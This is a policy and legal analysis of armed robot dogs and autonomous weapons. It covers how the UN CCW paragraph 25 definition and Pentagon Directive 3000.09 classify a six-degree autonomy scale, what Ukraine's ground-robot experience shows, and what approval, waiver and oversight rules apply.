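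Sari illustrates the legal difficulty with rocket launchers. A commander can know that launchers as a class are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. For this reason Sari disagrees with the ICRC's view that the commander must finish verifying the target before activating the weapon. Sari argues that the duty to verify continues until the weapon has found a particular target, which would leave some of the checking to the machine.

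At degree 6 the robot might have orders to hold the street, and it would decide who counts as an enemy, where and for how long. The link no longer affects whom it shoots. The robot could wrongly define a whole category of targets as well as mismatch a single person, for instance by concluding that anyone who carries water to the fighters is a target. Sari thinks full autonomy across the targeting process is unrealistic for now, because the weapon would need computing power and intelligence close to those of a headquarters, and even headquarters automate only separate tasks. A possible counter-example is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020, which a United Nations panel described as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari answers that the panel's account does not establish that the drone developed and validated its own targets.

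Sari's argument depends partly on the limits of onboard computers, and those limits may not last long. It also applies only to sophisticated machines. A robot that wandered anywhere and shot at anything warm and moving would also be unrestricted, and it would need very little computing power.

### The Pentagon's categories

The main American definitions are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December,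 about three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest available.

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them after activation with no more input from an operator. The category also covers "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the edition defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference.

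The US Congressional Research Service (2024) points out that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than how advanced the technology is. A gun triggered by a simple heat sensor would be autonomous, while a robot dog with excellent recognition software would be semi-autonomous if it could shoot only after an operator had chosen the target.

Degrees 2 and 3 are therefore semi-autonomous. Degree 1 also fits the wording, although it involves hardly any autonomy. The category is wide because many tasks come before and after the choice of target. Another article in Just Security lists the tasks in an engagement, including acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, pointing them out to the operator, aiming, and timing the shot. Software could do all of these in a semi-autonomous weapon.

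Under the Directive, degree 4 is operator-supervised autonomous, and degrees 5 and 6 are both autonomous. A robot allowed to fire only in one street for half an hour therefore gets the same label as a robot with no limits.

### Paragraph 25 of the UN report

The United Nations definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and paragraph 25 contains the definition. The paragraph is not legally binding, but states may use it as the starting point for a treaty. Exeter law professor Aurel Sari calls the definition a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

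The paragraph begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon cannot work without. A weather station that helps a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The United States objected to the phrase on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate. The United States wanted the text to make clear that the system as a whole finds and attacks the target, and that no single component has to do so.

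The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. Sari doubts this, because components can "operate together" much more loosely. In a network, the sensor that finds the target, the computer that checks it and the weapon that fires may all change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the "system" is. In the Chinese robot packs, for example, one robot might find targets and another shoot them. Neither may be autonomous alone, but the pair could be if nobody has to approve the shot. France supported a reading of the draft that would include such a pair, saying the components need not be in one physical place.

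The combination must also be "capable of" carrying out the attack. Sari thinks this phrase widens the definition considerably. Read literally, the definition could include a single sensor or computer merely because it might contribute to an attack. States might then have to give that equipment the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires for new weapons. Sari doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it. The paragraph's singular wording, "that is capable", eases the concern somewhat because it seems to refer to the whole combination and not to each part.

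The system must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The word "and" means that it must be able to do all three. Sari traces the long argument over this wording through the drafts. The group's 2019 conclusions used "or", and a draft of November 2024 used "and/or". States that wanted a broad definition feared loopholes. For example, a weapon could fall outside the definition if a person merely rubber-stamped the machine's proposals, since the machine would no longer be selecting the target by itself. Other states feared that a broad definition would include weapons that armies already use lawfully.

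The definition's verbs are also unclear. Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the group's discussions, from detecting an object to deciding that the law allows an attack on it. Sari would prefer to drop the word and use "select" for the whole process. South Africa proposed "positively identify", to add certainty and reliability, but a robot that often mistook pipes for rifles could then have fallen outside the definition. The adopted sentence omits "positively".

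Under paragraph 25, the attack must happen "in a way that results in loss of life". The United States had pressed for lethality to be part of the definition, whereas France did not want to define lethality because the law of armed conflict does not define it. Together with "capable of", the phrase most naturally means that the weapon can kill, whether or not a particular shot does. A robot dog with a rifle meets that test even when it is shooting at drones. The Pentagon's Directive also covers non-lethal force, so an autonomous robot dog that could only stun people would meet its definition but probably not the one in paragraph 25.

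Finally, all this must be possible "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The operator's approval at degree 3 is an intervention. At degree 4 the operator can intervene, but the robot can complete the attack if they do nothing, so the definition should apply.

Degree 5 is harder because a person has already chosen the class, the place and the time. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) stated that a system could still count as autonomous when a human operator set the parameters of the target. Later drafts added an exception for cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Turkey insisted on keeping this exception in full, and Italy also supported it. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair was still holding paragraph 25 back for possible changes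 that day. The exception is therefore safer to use as evidence of what delegates had in mind than as part of the adopted definition.

If the exception applies, whether the robot falls within the definition depends largely on how the commander words the order. "Shoot the four men who just went into number 12" refers to a specific group, so the robot would probably fall outside the definition, whereas "Shoot any armed man in this street" describes a class, so the robot would fall within it. In both cases the robot has to recognise the men by itself, and it could shoot the wrong four people even under the narrower order.

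### A robot that could fire alone but asks first

If the robot at the corner has software for degree 5 but its settings require the operator's approval before every shot, it fits both of the Directive's categories. It is autonomous because it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous because it is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This is a practical problem, since Just Security reports that some existing weapons could operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

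The Directive's review rules suggest that an autonomous mode matters even while it is switched off. They exempt a semi-autonomous weapon from extra senior review only if its designers did not intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. The words "capable of" in paragraph 25 also support this conclusion.

The argument for judging a weapon by the setting in use is that the law mostly regulates what people do with weapons. If an operator chooses the target, it seems strange to call the attack autonomous because the weapon has an autonomous mode that was not used. France's explanation of the draft leaned this way, saying that a system is not covered when a human does the targeting. Judging by capability could also include many defensive guns that have both manual and automatic modes.

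That last objection is weaker than it looks, because a broad definition does not have to mean a broad ban. France itself told the meeting that the description does not determine which weapons to prohibit or restrict. A setting is also a weak basis for classifying a machine if a soldier can change it in a few seconds, and it might even change automatically. Turkey argued in the same debate that some systems need limited autonomy to finish their mission or defend themselves when communications fail. A robot designed this way could request approval to fire in every demonstration but fire without it once its radio was jammed.

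The most sensible solution is to classify the machine by the most autonomous mode already installed, and each attack by the mode in use. The robot at the corner is then an autonomous weapon that its operator is using at degree 3.

"Capable" should cover only what a robot can do in its current form. If it included anything an engineer could add later, almost every remote-controlled gun with a camera and a computer would count as autonomous. A robot that needs new recognition software before it can fire on its own is not yet capable of doing so. Neither is a robot with a physical lock that only the operator can release, until somebody removes the lock.

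### Where the definitions differ and where known robots fit

The table applies both definitions to the six degrees, assuming that the robot has no mode installed that is more autonomous than the degree listed. The last column relies on what manufacturers, armies and state media have said about the systems described earlier.

| Degree | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 | Publicly described robots |
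|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semi-autonomous at most | Outside | SPUR; American "robotic goat" |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Outside | None clearly; possibly the Chinese shotgun wolf and "robotic tiger" |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Vision 60 with SENTRY; Chinese robot wolves; probably CODiAQ |
| 4 | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside | None known |
| 5 | Autonomous | Inside, perhaps except when the order names a specific group | None known |
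| 6 | Autonomous | Inside | None known |

The two texts agree on most of the scale, but other official views sometimes differ. Sari recounts that in 2018 the United Kingdom suggested the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. That would keep the gun out of the autonomous category, whereas the Directive's wording puts it at degree 4 when it runs automatically under supervision. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, but many delegations in the UN group would exclude them because another CCW protocol already regulates them. Even so, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

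CODiAQ's placement at degree 3 is less certain than that of the other systems there, because some of Skyborne's wording about who fires could also describe degree 4. The US Army's "lone wolf" turret could be anywhere from degree 1 to degree 3, since the Army has not explained how much of the targeting the turret's software does. There is too little information to place Russia's M-81 or the rifle-carrying robot from China's 2024 exercise with Cambodia.

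These placements describe how people say they use the robots. Public descriptions do not show whether the SENTRY robot, CODiAQ or the Chinese wolves already have a more autonomous mode installed. If one of them does, it belongs at degree 3 by the mode in use and at degree 4 or 5 by its capability.

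## The military case for armed robot dogs

Supporters of armed robot dogs want to send a machine where a soldier would otherwise have to go. Some also want its software to do more of the aiming and firing. That needs a separate justification, because a robot can keep soldiers out of danger even if a person controls every shot.

### Sending the robot first

Soldiers landing on a beach have the sea behind them and little cover in front. Wang Rui, a vehicle commander in a Chinese amphibious brigade, told Chinese media that massed assaults used to risk heavy casualties. Under the new method he described, robot wolves and other unmanned equipment open the way and soldiers follow, according to the Hong Kong news site Sing Tao Headline (2026).

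When soldiers enter a building, the first one through the door is in great danger. A robot dog can climb the stairs and show its operator the next room, and if someone shoots it, the army loses only a machine. Popular Science suggested in 2021 that an armed robot could also draw fire, wasting the enemy's ammunition while soldiers moved to better positions.

Ukrainian troops have used a wheeled robot as a decoy in Kostiantynivka, a city in eastern Ukraine. Eight Russian soldiers had entered an abandoned building, and Ukrainian commanders judged they had too few troops nearby to clear it safely. According to David Kirichenko's Forbes analysis, carried by Dnes.bg, they sent three robots: the decoy, one that reportedly took 300 kg of explosives in through the back and blew up, and one that brought equipment to the Ukrainian soldiers around the building.

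Gunners are also at risk because firing reveals where they are. Defense One (2025) reported that Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, wrote that Ukrainian forces prefer to mount weapons on ground robots for sustained fire during an assault, since anyone firing from outside a prepared position is exposed. The Chinese analyst Song Zhongping made a similar point about the shotgun-carrying robot wolf, telling Global Times that people who shoot down drones are themselves targets for drones.

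Supporters also argue that a robot can wait before shooting. A soldier who meets a figure in a dark corridor may have less than a second to decide, and may shoot out of fear. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot need not protect itself when it is unsure of its target, so it can hold its fire. However, the operator of a remote-controlled robot isn't in danger either, so this argument doesn't justify removing the operator. It is also weaker when soldiers are close behind the robot, because waiting puts them at risk.

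Two Ukrainian operations show that operators can use the opportunity to wait in different ways. In the Kharkiv region in summer 2025, one robot blew itself up at a Russian trench while others held back and watched. Someone raised a cardboard sign offering surrender, and two Russian soldiers walked out. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes this alongside an attack on a school in Kupiansk in February 2026, in which robots brought down the building with at least nine Russian soldiers inside. One soldier crawled out, and an exploding drone killed him. The law would have protected him if he was too badly wounded to fight, but the account does not say whether he was.

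### Why some want more autonomy

The main practical argument for autonomy is that radio links fail. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician who drove a tracked robot daily in Afghanistan in 2013, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that his team regularly lost contact with the robot behind buildings and in ditches. Lost contact was the most common reason its missions failed, and the team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. An armed robot dog could lose its signal the same way in a stairwell, even without enemy jamming.

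Jamming makes the problem worse. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that a cable limits the robot's range and that a blast or rough ground can cut it. Satellite links have helped Ukraine, but Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) reports that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded equipment to jam the frequencies of Starlink, the satellite internet service that many Ukrainian robots rely on.

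There is good evidence that some autonomy helps. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often to crash explosives into a target. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), a CSIS report based on dozens of interviews found that software for the last part of the flight raised their hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software doesn't need a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot. A pilot normally chooses the target before the software takes over, which corresponds to degree 2 on the scale above. The finding is therefore strong evidence for letting software track a target, but little evidence on whether to let it choose one.

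Staffing is another reason to automate robot dogs. Oleksandr Yabchanka, a captain in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said in 2025 that ground robots had reduced the risk to soldiers but not the number of people needed, because each robot requires a crew (reported in Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*). Bidochko likewise wrote in 2026 that each additional drone generally needs another operator. An army that wants one person to direct a pack of robot dogs must therefore automate part of the operator's work. It could start with driving, which takes up much of an operator's time and doesn't involve deciding whom to shoot.

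Defence against drones is the most convincing case for automatic fire. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cross the shotgun wolf's claimed 100-metre range in 3.6 seconds, which leaves an operator very little time to notice it, aim and fire over a delayed video link. This argument doesn't justify automatic fire at people, because a person on foot takes more than a minute to walk the same distance.

The last argument is that rivals are building these machines too. In June 2024, after China had shown a rifle-carrying robot dog in Cambodia, the US House of Representatives amended the annual defence bill to require the Pentagon to assess the threat. The amendment did not order the Pentagon to build anything. Shane reported that nobody in the chamber objected, although the amendment still had to survive negotiations with the Senate.

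The best answer to an armed robot dog may be a cheap drone or a jammer, so a rival's robot dog is not by itself a reason to build one. Competition is a stronger reason to automate if autonomous robots consistently beat remote-controlled ones. But Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the Ukrainian ground-robot unit NC13, says in *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) that the contest depends on who can use a technology on a large scale, not on who invented it.

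### The evidence from Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots run on wheels or tracks rather than legs, but their use since 2025 is the best available test of these arguments. Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Rivero. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to a record 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

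Very few of these missions involve shooting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots, Bidochko found that combat accounts for 2% of the robots' tasks. About 95% are supply runs or evacuations. If the 2% share applied across the army, October's total would include roughly 630 combat missions.

Deccan Herald's much higher figure of more than 9,000 missions by armed robots in March 2026 is probably a mistake. Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) cites a Defence Ministry count of 9,072 missions that month and describes them as logistics and evacuation.

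Enemy drones destroy many of the robots. The head of the manufacturer Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. A soldier from the 3rd Assault Brigade told Kirichenko that FPV drones eventually destroy 75–80% of ground robots and that units lose very few to jamming. The soldier's account only partly weakens the claim that lost links are the main obstacle, because a robot stranded by a broken link is an easy target, and its unit may attribute the loss to the drone that hits it.

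It is hard to say how many soldiers the robots have saved. Rivero writes that the Ukrainian General Staff reports that casualties fell by up to 30%. Bidochko describes what seems to be the same figure as a 2024 model's estimate of how much systematic use could reduce casualties in the units that robots support. It is therefore more cautious to treat the 30% as a forecast.

NC13 calculated that it would have needed 2,300 infantry soldiers to achieve what its robots did in 164 assaults, and that half of them would have been killed or wounded, according to Головне в Україні's *CNN*, a Ukrainian summary of a CNN report. That is about seven casualties per assault. The calculation assumes that commanders would have ordered all those assaults even without robots, which is doubtful in an army so short of infantry. Some of the benefit is still hard to dispute, since a robot that crosses mined ground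 to collect a wounded soldier spares a stretcher team the journey.

#### The attack near Dobropillya

A clear recent example of robots in a gunfight comes from north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026), a BBC Science Focus article, describes how a five-man Russian squad slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Ukrainian operators attacked with three aerial drones and two ground robots, each armed with a large-calibre machine gun. All five Russians died, and no Ukrainian infantry took part.

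The account closely matches a video that Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment released in July 2026. The regiment's drone commander told Kramarenko (*The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*) that intercepted radio messages showed the Russians reporting machine-gun fire without realising it came from robots. The commander said that one Russian ran to a neighbouring building, where a heavy drone hit him, and that the robots returned undamaged.

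People controlled the attack throughout. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, is a tracked machine that weighs several hundred kilograms and can fire accurately at up to a kilometre. razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot* (2026) says that the robot's operator aims by hand with help from automatic guidance software. The machine's top speed is only 7 km/h, and according to the article, such an attack could stall if the enemy jammed the link or left before the robots arrived.

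The engagement shows that remote-controlled guns can defeat a small, isolated group without putting infantry in the line of fire. It is weaker evidence of how often this works, because the regiment chose which operation to publicise and its account is the main source for the details. The robots also had help from the air. Operators usually need a drone overhead to see what is around a ground robot, because the robot's own view is low and narrow.

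#### Assaults, defence and failure

Failures are less visible, but a large robot assault seems to have failed near Lyman in late October 2026. Russian sources said that Ukraine sent 28 ground robots, 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosives. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) noted that the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. According to David Axe's account, carried by 24 Kanal, it was the largest confirmed robot assault of the war, Russian drones beat it back, and the footage does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack.

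Robots have done better in defence. Ukrainian officers said that a single Droid TW 12.7 held a position for 45 days in 2025, leaving every two days for maintenance and ammunition. In LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*, Zinkevych said the Russians never realised a robot was there and never hit it. But Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, doubts that ground robots can hold territory alone, and compares using them this way to using tanks without infantry.

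In July 2026, Ukraine also landed a machine-gun robot from an unmanned boat on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. This is the closest combat parallel to the landings that Chinese robot wolves rehearse. The brigade said the robot engaged targets, but Noone found the outcome of the raid unclear.

Ukraine has strong reasons to automate because it is outnumbered, Russia jams its radio links, and it has a great deal of combat footage for training software. Even so, CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely on its own. Bidochko lists the current priorities as navigating without satellites, spotting hazards and possible threats, and continuing or returning after the link fails. According to the Lowy Institute, the Droid's manufacturer has added software that detects and identifies people for the operator. This brings its robots close to target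 nomination.

Zinkevych wants far more robots but insists that a person make the final decision, because software might mistake a friend for an enemy or malfunction. Tollast expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy and probably achieve it on a large scale. For now, Ukraine's experience supports arming ground robots much more strongly than letting them choose whom to shoot.

### What carries over to legged robots

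An armed robot dog can take a soldier's place at a doorway, much as a tracked robot takes a gunner's place in a field. But like the tracked robot, it needs operators, relies on a radio link that can fail, and has very little protection from exploding drones.

Robot dogs cannot reproduce the results of the heaviest weapons. One of the robots that brought down the school at Kupiansk carried more than 225 kg of explosives, and the one that blew up inside the building at Kostiantynivka reportedly carried 300 kg. A Chinese robot wolf can carry only 20–25 kg. Chinese television gave the wolf's firing range as 100 metres, about a tenth of the Droid's. Robot dogs also lack the endurance for anything like the 45-day defence. The CODiAQ runs for little more than two hours, whereas the Droid returned for service only every two days.

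Legs would help with some problems Ukrainian operators describe. In the CNN report, one robot got stuck on aluminium debris with its wheels spinning. Rivero once spent nearly 40 minutes easing a tracked robot down a shallow ravine because none of its four cameras showed what lay under the tracks. A quadruped that places its own feet would spare the operator much of that work. Tollast thinks quadrupeds are much more likely than humanoid robots to reach the front, though Noone says even the latest machine vision struggles with the churned-up ground there.

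Cost may matter as much as terrain. Ukraine accepts heavy losses of ground robots because some of them cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars. The American CODiAQ contract works out at about $464,000 per robot, including weapons, training and support. At that price, a commander may hesitate to send one through a door to check for armed defenders. China's manufacturers are better placed to make armed quadrupeds cheap enough to lose. The best use for legged robots is therefore a short trip into a building or tunnel with soldiers close by, roughly what American special operations units have been testing.

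### Would leaders use force more readily?

The main objection to protecting soldiers this way is that it could make leaders more willing to use force. Deaths among a country's own troops can turn voters against a war, so a leader who expects none has one less reason not to use force.

The evidence comes mostly from aerial drones. In a Gallup poll of March 2013, 65% of Americans supported drone strikes in other countries against suspected terrorists. Support fell to 41% when the suspects were US citizens living abroad. Gallup didn't ask about the same missions carried out by soldiers, so the poll cannot show that people supported the strikes because of the lower risk.

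Survey experiments are better suited to that question. Researchers give randomly chosen groups descriptions of a mission that differ only in a detail, such as the weapon, and compare the answers. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran a series of these experiments with Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They found that drones affect support for force, but that the effect depends on the circumstances.

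Drones may also make a crisis less dangerous once it has begun. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals played out crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They responded with more restraint when the loss was a drone. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it might kill 150 people and would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Lin-Greenberg also describes an emerging consensus among scholars that drones make leaders more willing to start using force.

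Defenders of armed robots reply that the same objection would apply to tanks, artillery and bombers, which also reduce the risk to the side that has them. Few people think an army should give these up to make its government more cautious. The American campaign in Libya in 2011 supports their point. The Obama administration told Congress that the operation did not need congressional approval under the War Powers Resolution, a law that limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities. One reason it gave was that the operation involved no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. Crewed aircraft flew much of the campaign, so low risk had weakened a check on the use of force even without robots.

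Robots are therefore not a special case, but if low risk already makes force easier to order, a weapon that further lowers the risk to soldiers could add to the problem. Still, it seems wrong to expose soldiers to avoidable danger merely to discourage their leaders from using force. The better remedy is to strengthen political checks, for example by requiring a legislature's approval whether or not soldiers are at risk.

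Artillery and aircraft can destroy a house from a safe distance, but searching it or capturing someone inside has meant sending people in. A robot dog that goes in first would make such raids less risky, and governments might order more of them. The war in Ukraine doesn't test whether they would, because Russia invaded and Ukraine had to fight anyway. But at Kostiantynivka, commanders used robots to attack when they thought they had too few soldiers to do so safely. A government considering a raid abroad could reason the same way.

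## Governments that prefer national rules or a narrow ban

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic lists the United States, Russia, Israel and China among the countries that invest heavily in military AI and have opposed negotiating a broad treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel say that existing law is enough. China says it would support a ban, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that an armed robot dog would almost certainly fall outside it.

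### The American standard

The United States argues that a machine's autonomy leaves no gap in the law, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already bind the people who use weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) finds two other recurring arguments in American statements at the UN talks. One is that a fixed standard of control would handicap American forces against enemies who ignored it, and the other is that designers, commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the software does.

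The United States prefers its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term and explains that the right level can vary between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. On that view, a robot dog might be allowed to fire at drones automatically but need an operator's approval before firing at people.

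In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Control suggests that a person can direct or stop the weapon during an attack, whereas judgment can be exercised entirely beforehand. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander who studied a street and released a robot at degree 5 for half an hour could meet this standard, even if the robot then shot a man in a doorway whom nobody had seen.

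In another 2018 paper, the United States argued that automated identification and aiming could help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. That may well be true of some guided missiles, but it doesn't show that a robot dog can recognise a lawful target in a street.

Critics of the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", object that if almost any level can be appropriate, it is hard to prove that a particular level was inappropriate. Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague. But Just Security finds "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters prefer, equally ambiguous. The better defence of the American standard is that Directive 3000.09 attaches a procedure to it.

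### What the Directive requires

Some of the requirements apply whether or not a person approves each shot. The Department of Defense must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. For a robot dog, the tests should include decoys, jamming and people who hide. The weapon has to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The controls must show clearly which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. Operators need training in the system's limits, and engineers have to test later changes to the software.

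The Directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. It gives no error rate and leaves the Pentagon's research chief to set the minimum thresholds. Two robot dogs that mistake pipes for rifles at very different rates could therefore both pass, depending on what officials accept.

When the Pentagon buys or modifies the weapon, lawyers must also check that it complies with American and international law, especially the law of war.

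Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval as well. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The first review examines the design, including whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. By the second review, tests must have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

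Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

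The last three exemptions cover only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. This greatly affects robot dogs, because most carry weapons suited to attacking people.

### What an armed robot dog would have to pass

The table applies these rules to the six degrees of autonomy described earlier. Nearly all these robots would need the testing, and all would need the legal review. A purely remote-controlled gun at degree 1 might fall outside the Directive, but the Pentagon's general policy on the law of war would still require lawyers to review it.

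| Robot dog and its use | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees 1 to 3, with no autonomous mode | No | An operator selects every target |
| Degree 3, with a mode for firing at people without approval | Yes | The Directive includes weapons that have both kinds of mode |
| Degree 4, against drones attacking a staffed base | No | Supervised defence against objects is exempt |
| Degree 4, against drones attacking a foot patrol | Probably | A patrol is neither a base nor a crewed vehicle |
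| Degree 4, against people | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons do not cover people |
| Degree 5, against people or drones | Yes | No operator supervises the attack |
| Degree 6 | Yes, and it should fail | Its makers could not show that it would keep to a set time and area |

For the foot patrol, the exemption could depend on how the mission is described. A robot dog is itself an uncrewed vehicle, so an official could argue that its gun was defending the robot and that the soldiers beside it benefited incidentally. The Directive doesn't clearly rule this out, but it does require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding.

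The Directive also covers software updates that move a robot from degree 3 to degree 4. Turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one requires senior approval unless the new use is exempt, and commanders in the field may not make such a change on their own authority. On paper, this is a good safeguard against an update quietly removing the operator, but it relies on the unit reporting the change.

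The CODiAQ, which American special operations units are due to evaluate, would probably need no senior approval if an operator does choose every target. If it had an autonomous mode for use against people, it would be unclear whether the "combat evaluations" its manufacturer has announced counted as fielding. The Directive does not count tests, exercises and experiments as fielding, but an evaluation during a real raid looks much more like operational use. Because a private company developed the robot, the Pentagon might skip the review before development and conduct only the one before fielding.

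### Secrecy, waivers and changes of policy

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The lack of known cases could mean that the review deters risky projects, that it takes place in secret, or that the exemptions cover everything the armed forces have wanted so far.

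The Pentagon's deputy secretary can also waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need", though the separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The waiver removes the stage at which officials outside the project can refuse a weapon, and it does so in wartime, when commanders are under most pressure to accept one that isn't ready. Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. The Pentagon must also report changes to the Directive within 30 days and, until 2029, send the defence committees a yearly account of approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons. None of these rules gives legislators a veto over the decisions reported to them.

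Human Rights Watch calls the Directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, and the Harvard clinic warns that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision had added no major new limits but had turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow. Developers can now see more easily how to get a weapon approved, although the review can still stop a bad one.

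The other weakness is that the government can rewrite its own policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the overdue update of the Directive, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It requires testing and keeps commanders accountable, but it doesn't repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a robot dog at degree 4 could satisfy. The new Directive may keep the older standard, but that standard could change without a vote in Congress or the agreement of another country.

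The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, which it revised without announcement in April 2026, also anticipates a smaller human role. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes an expected shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. The chapter says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but it is about the future and authorises no particular weapon. It also warns that relying only on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

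NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the Directive does not require this. The official may have been describing practice, which can change with less public notice than a written policy. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

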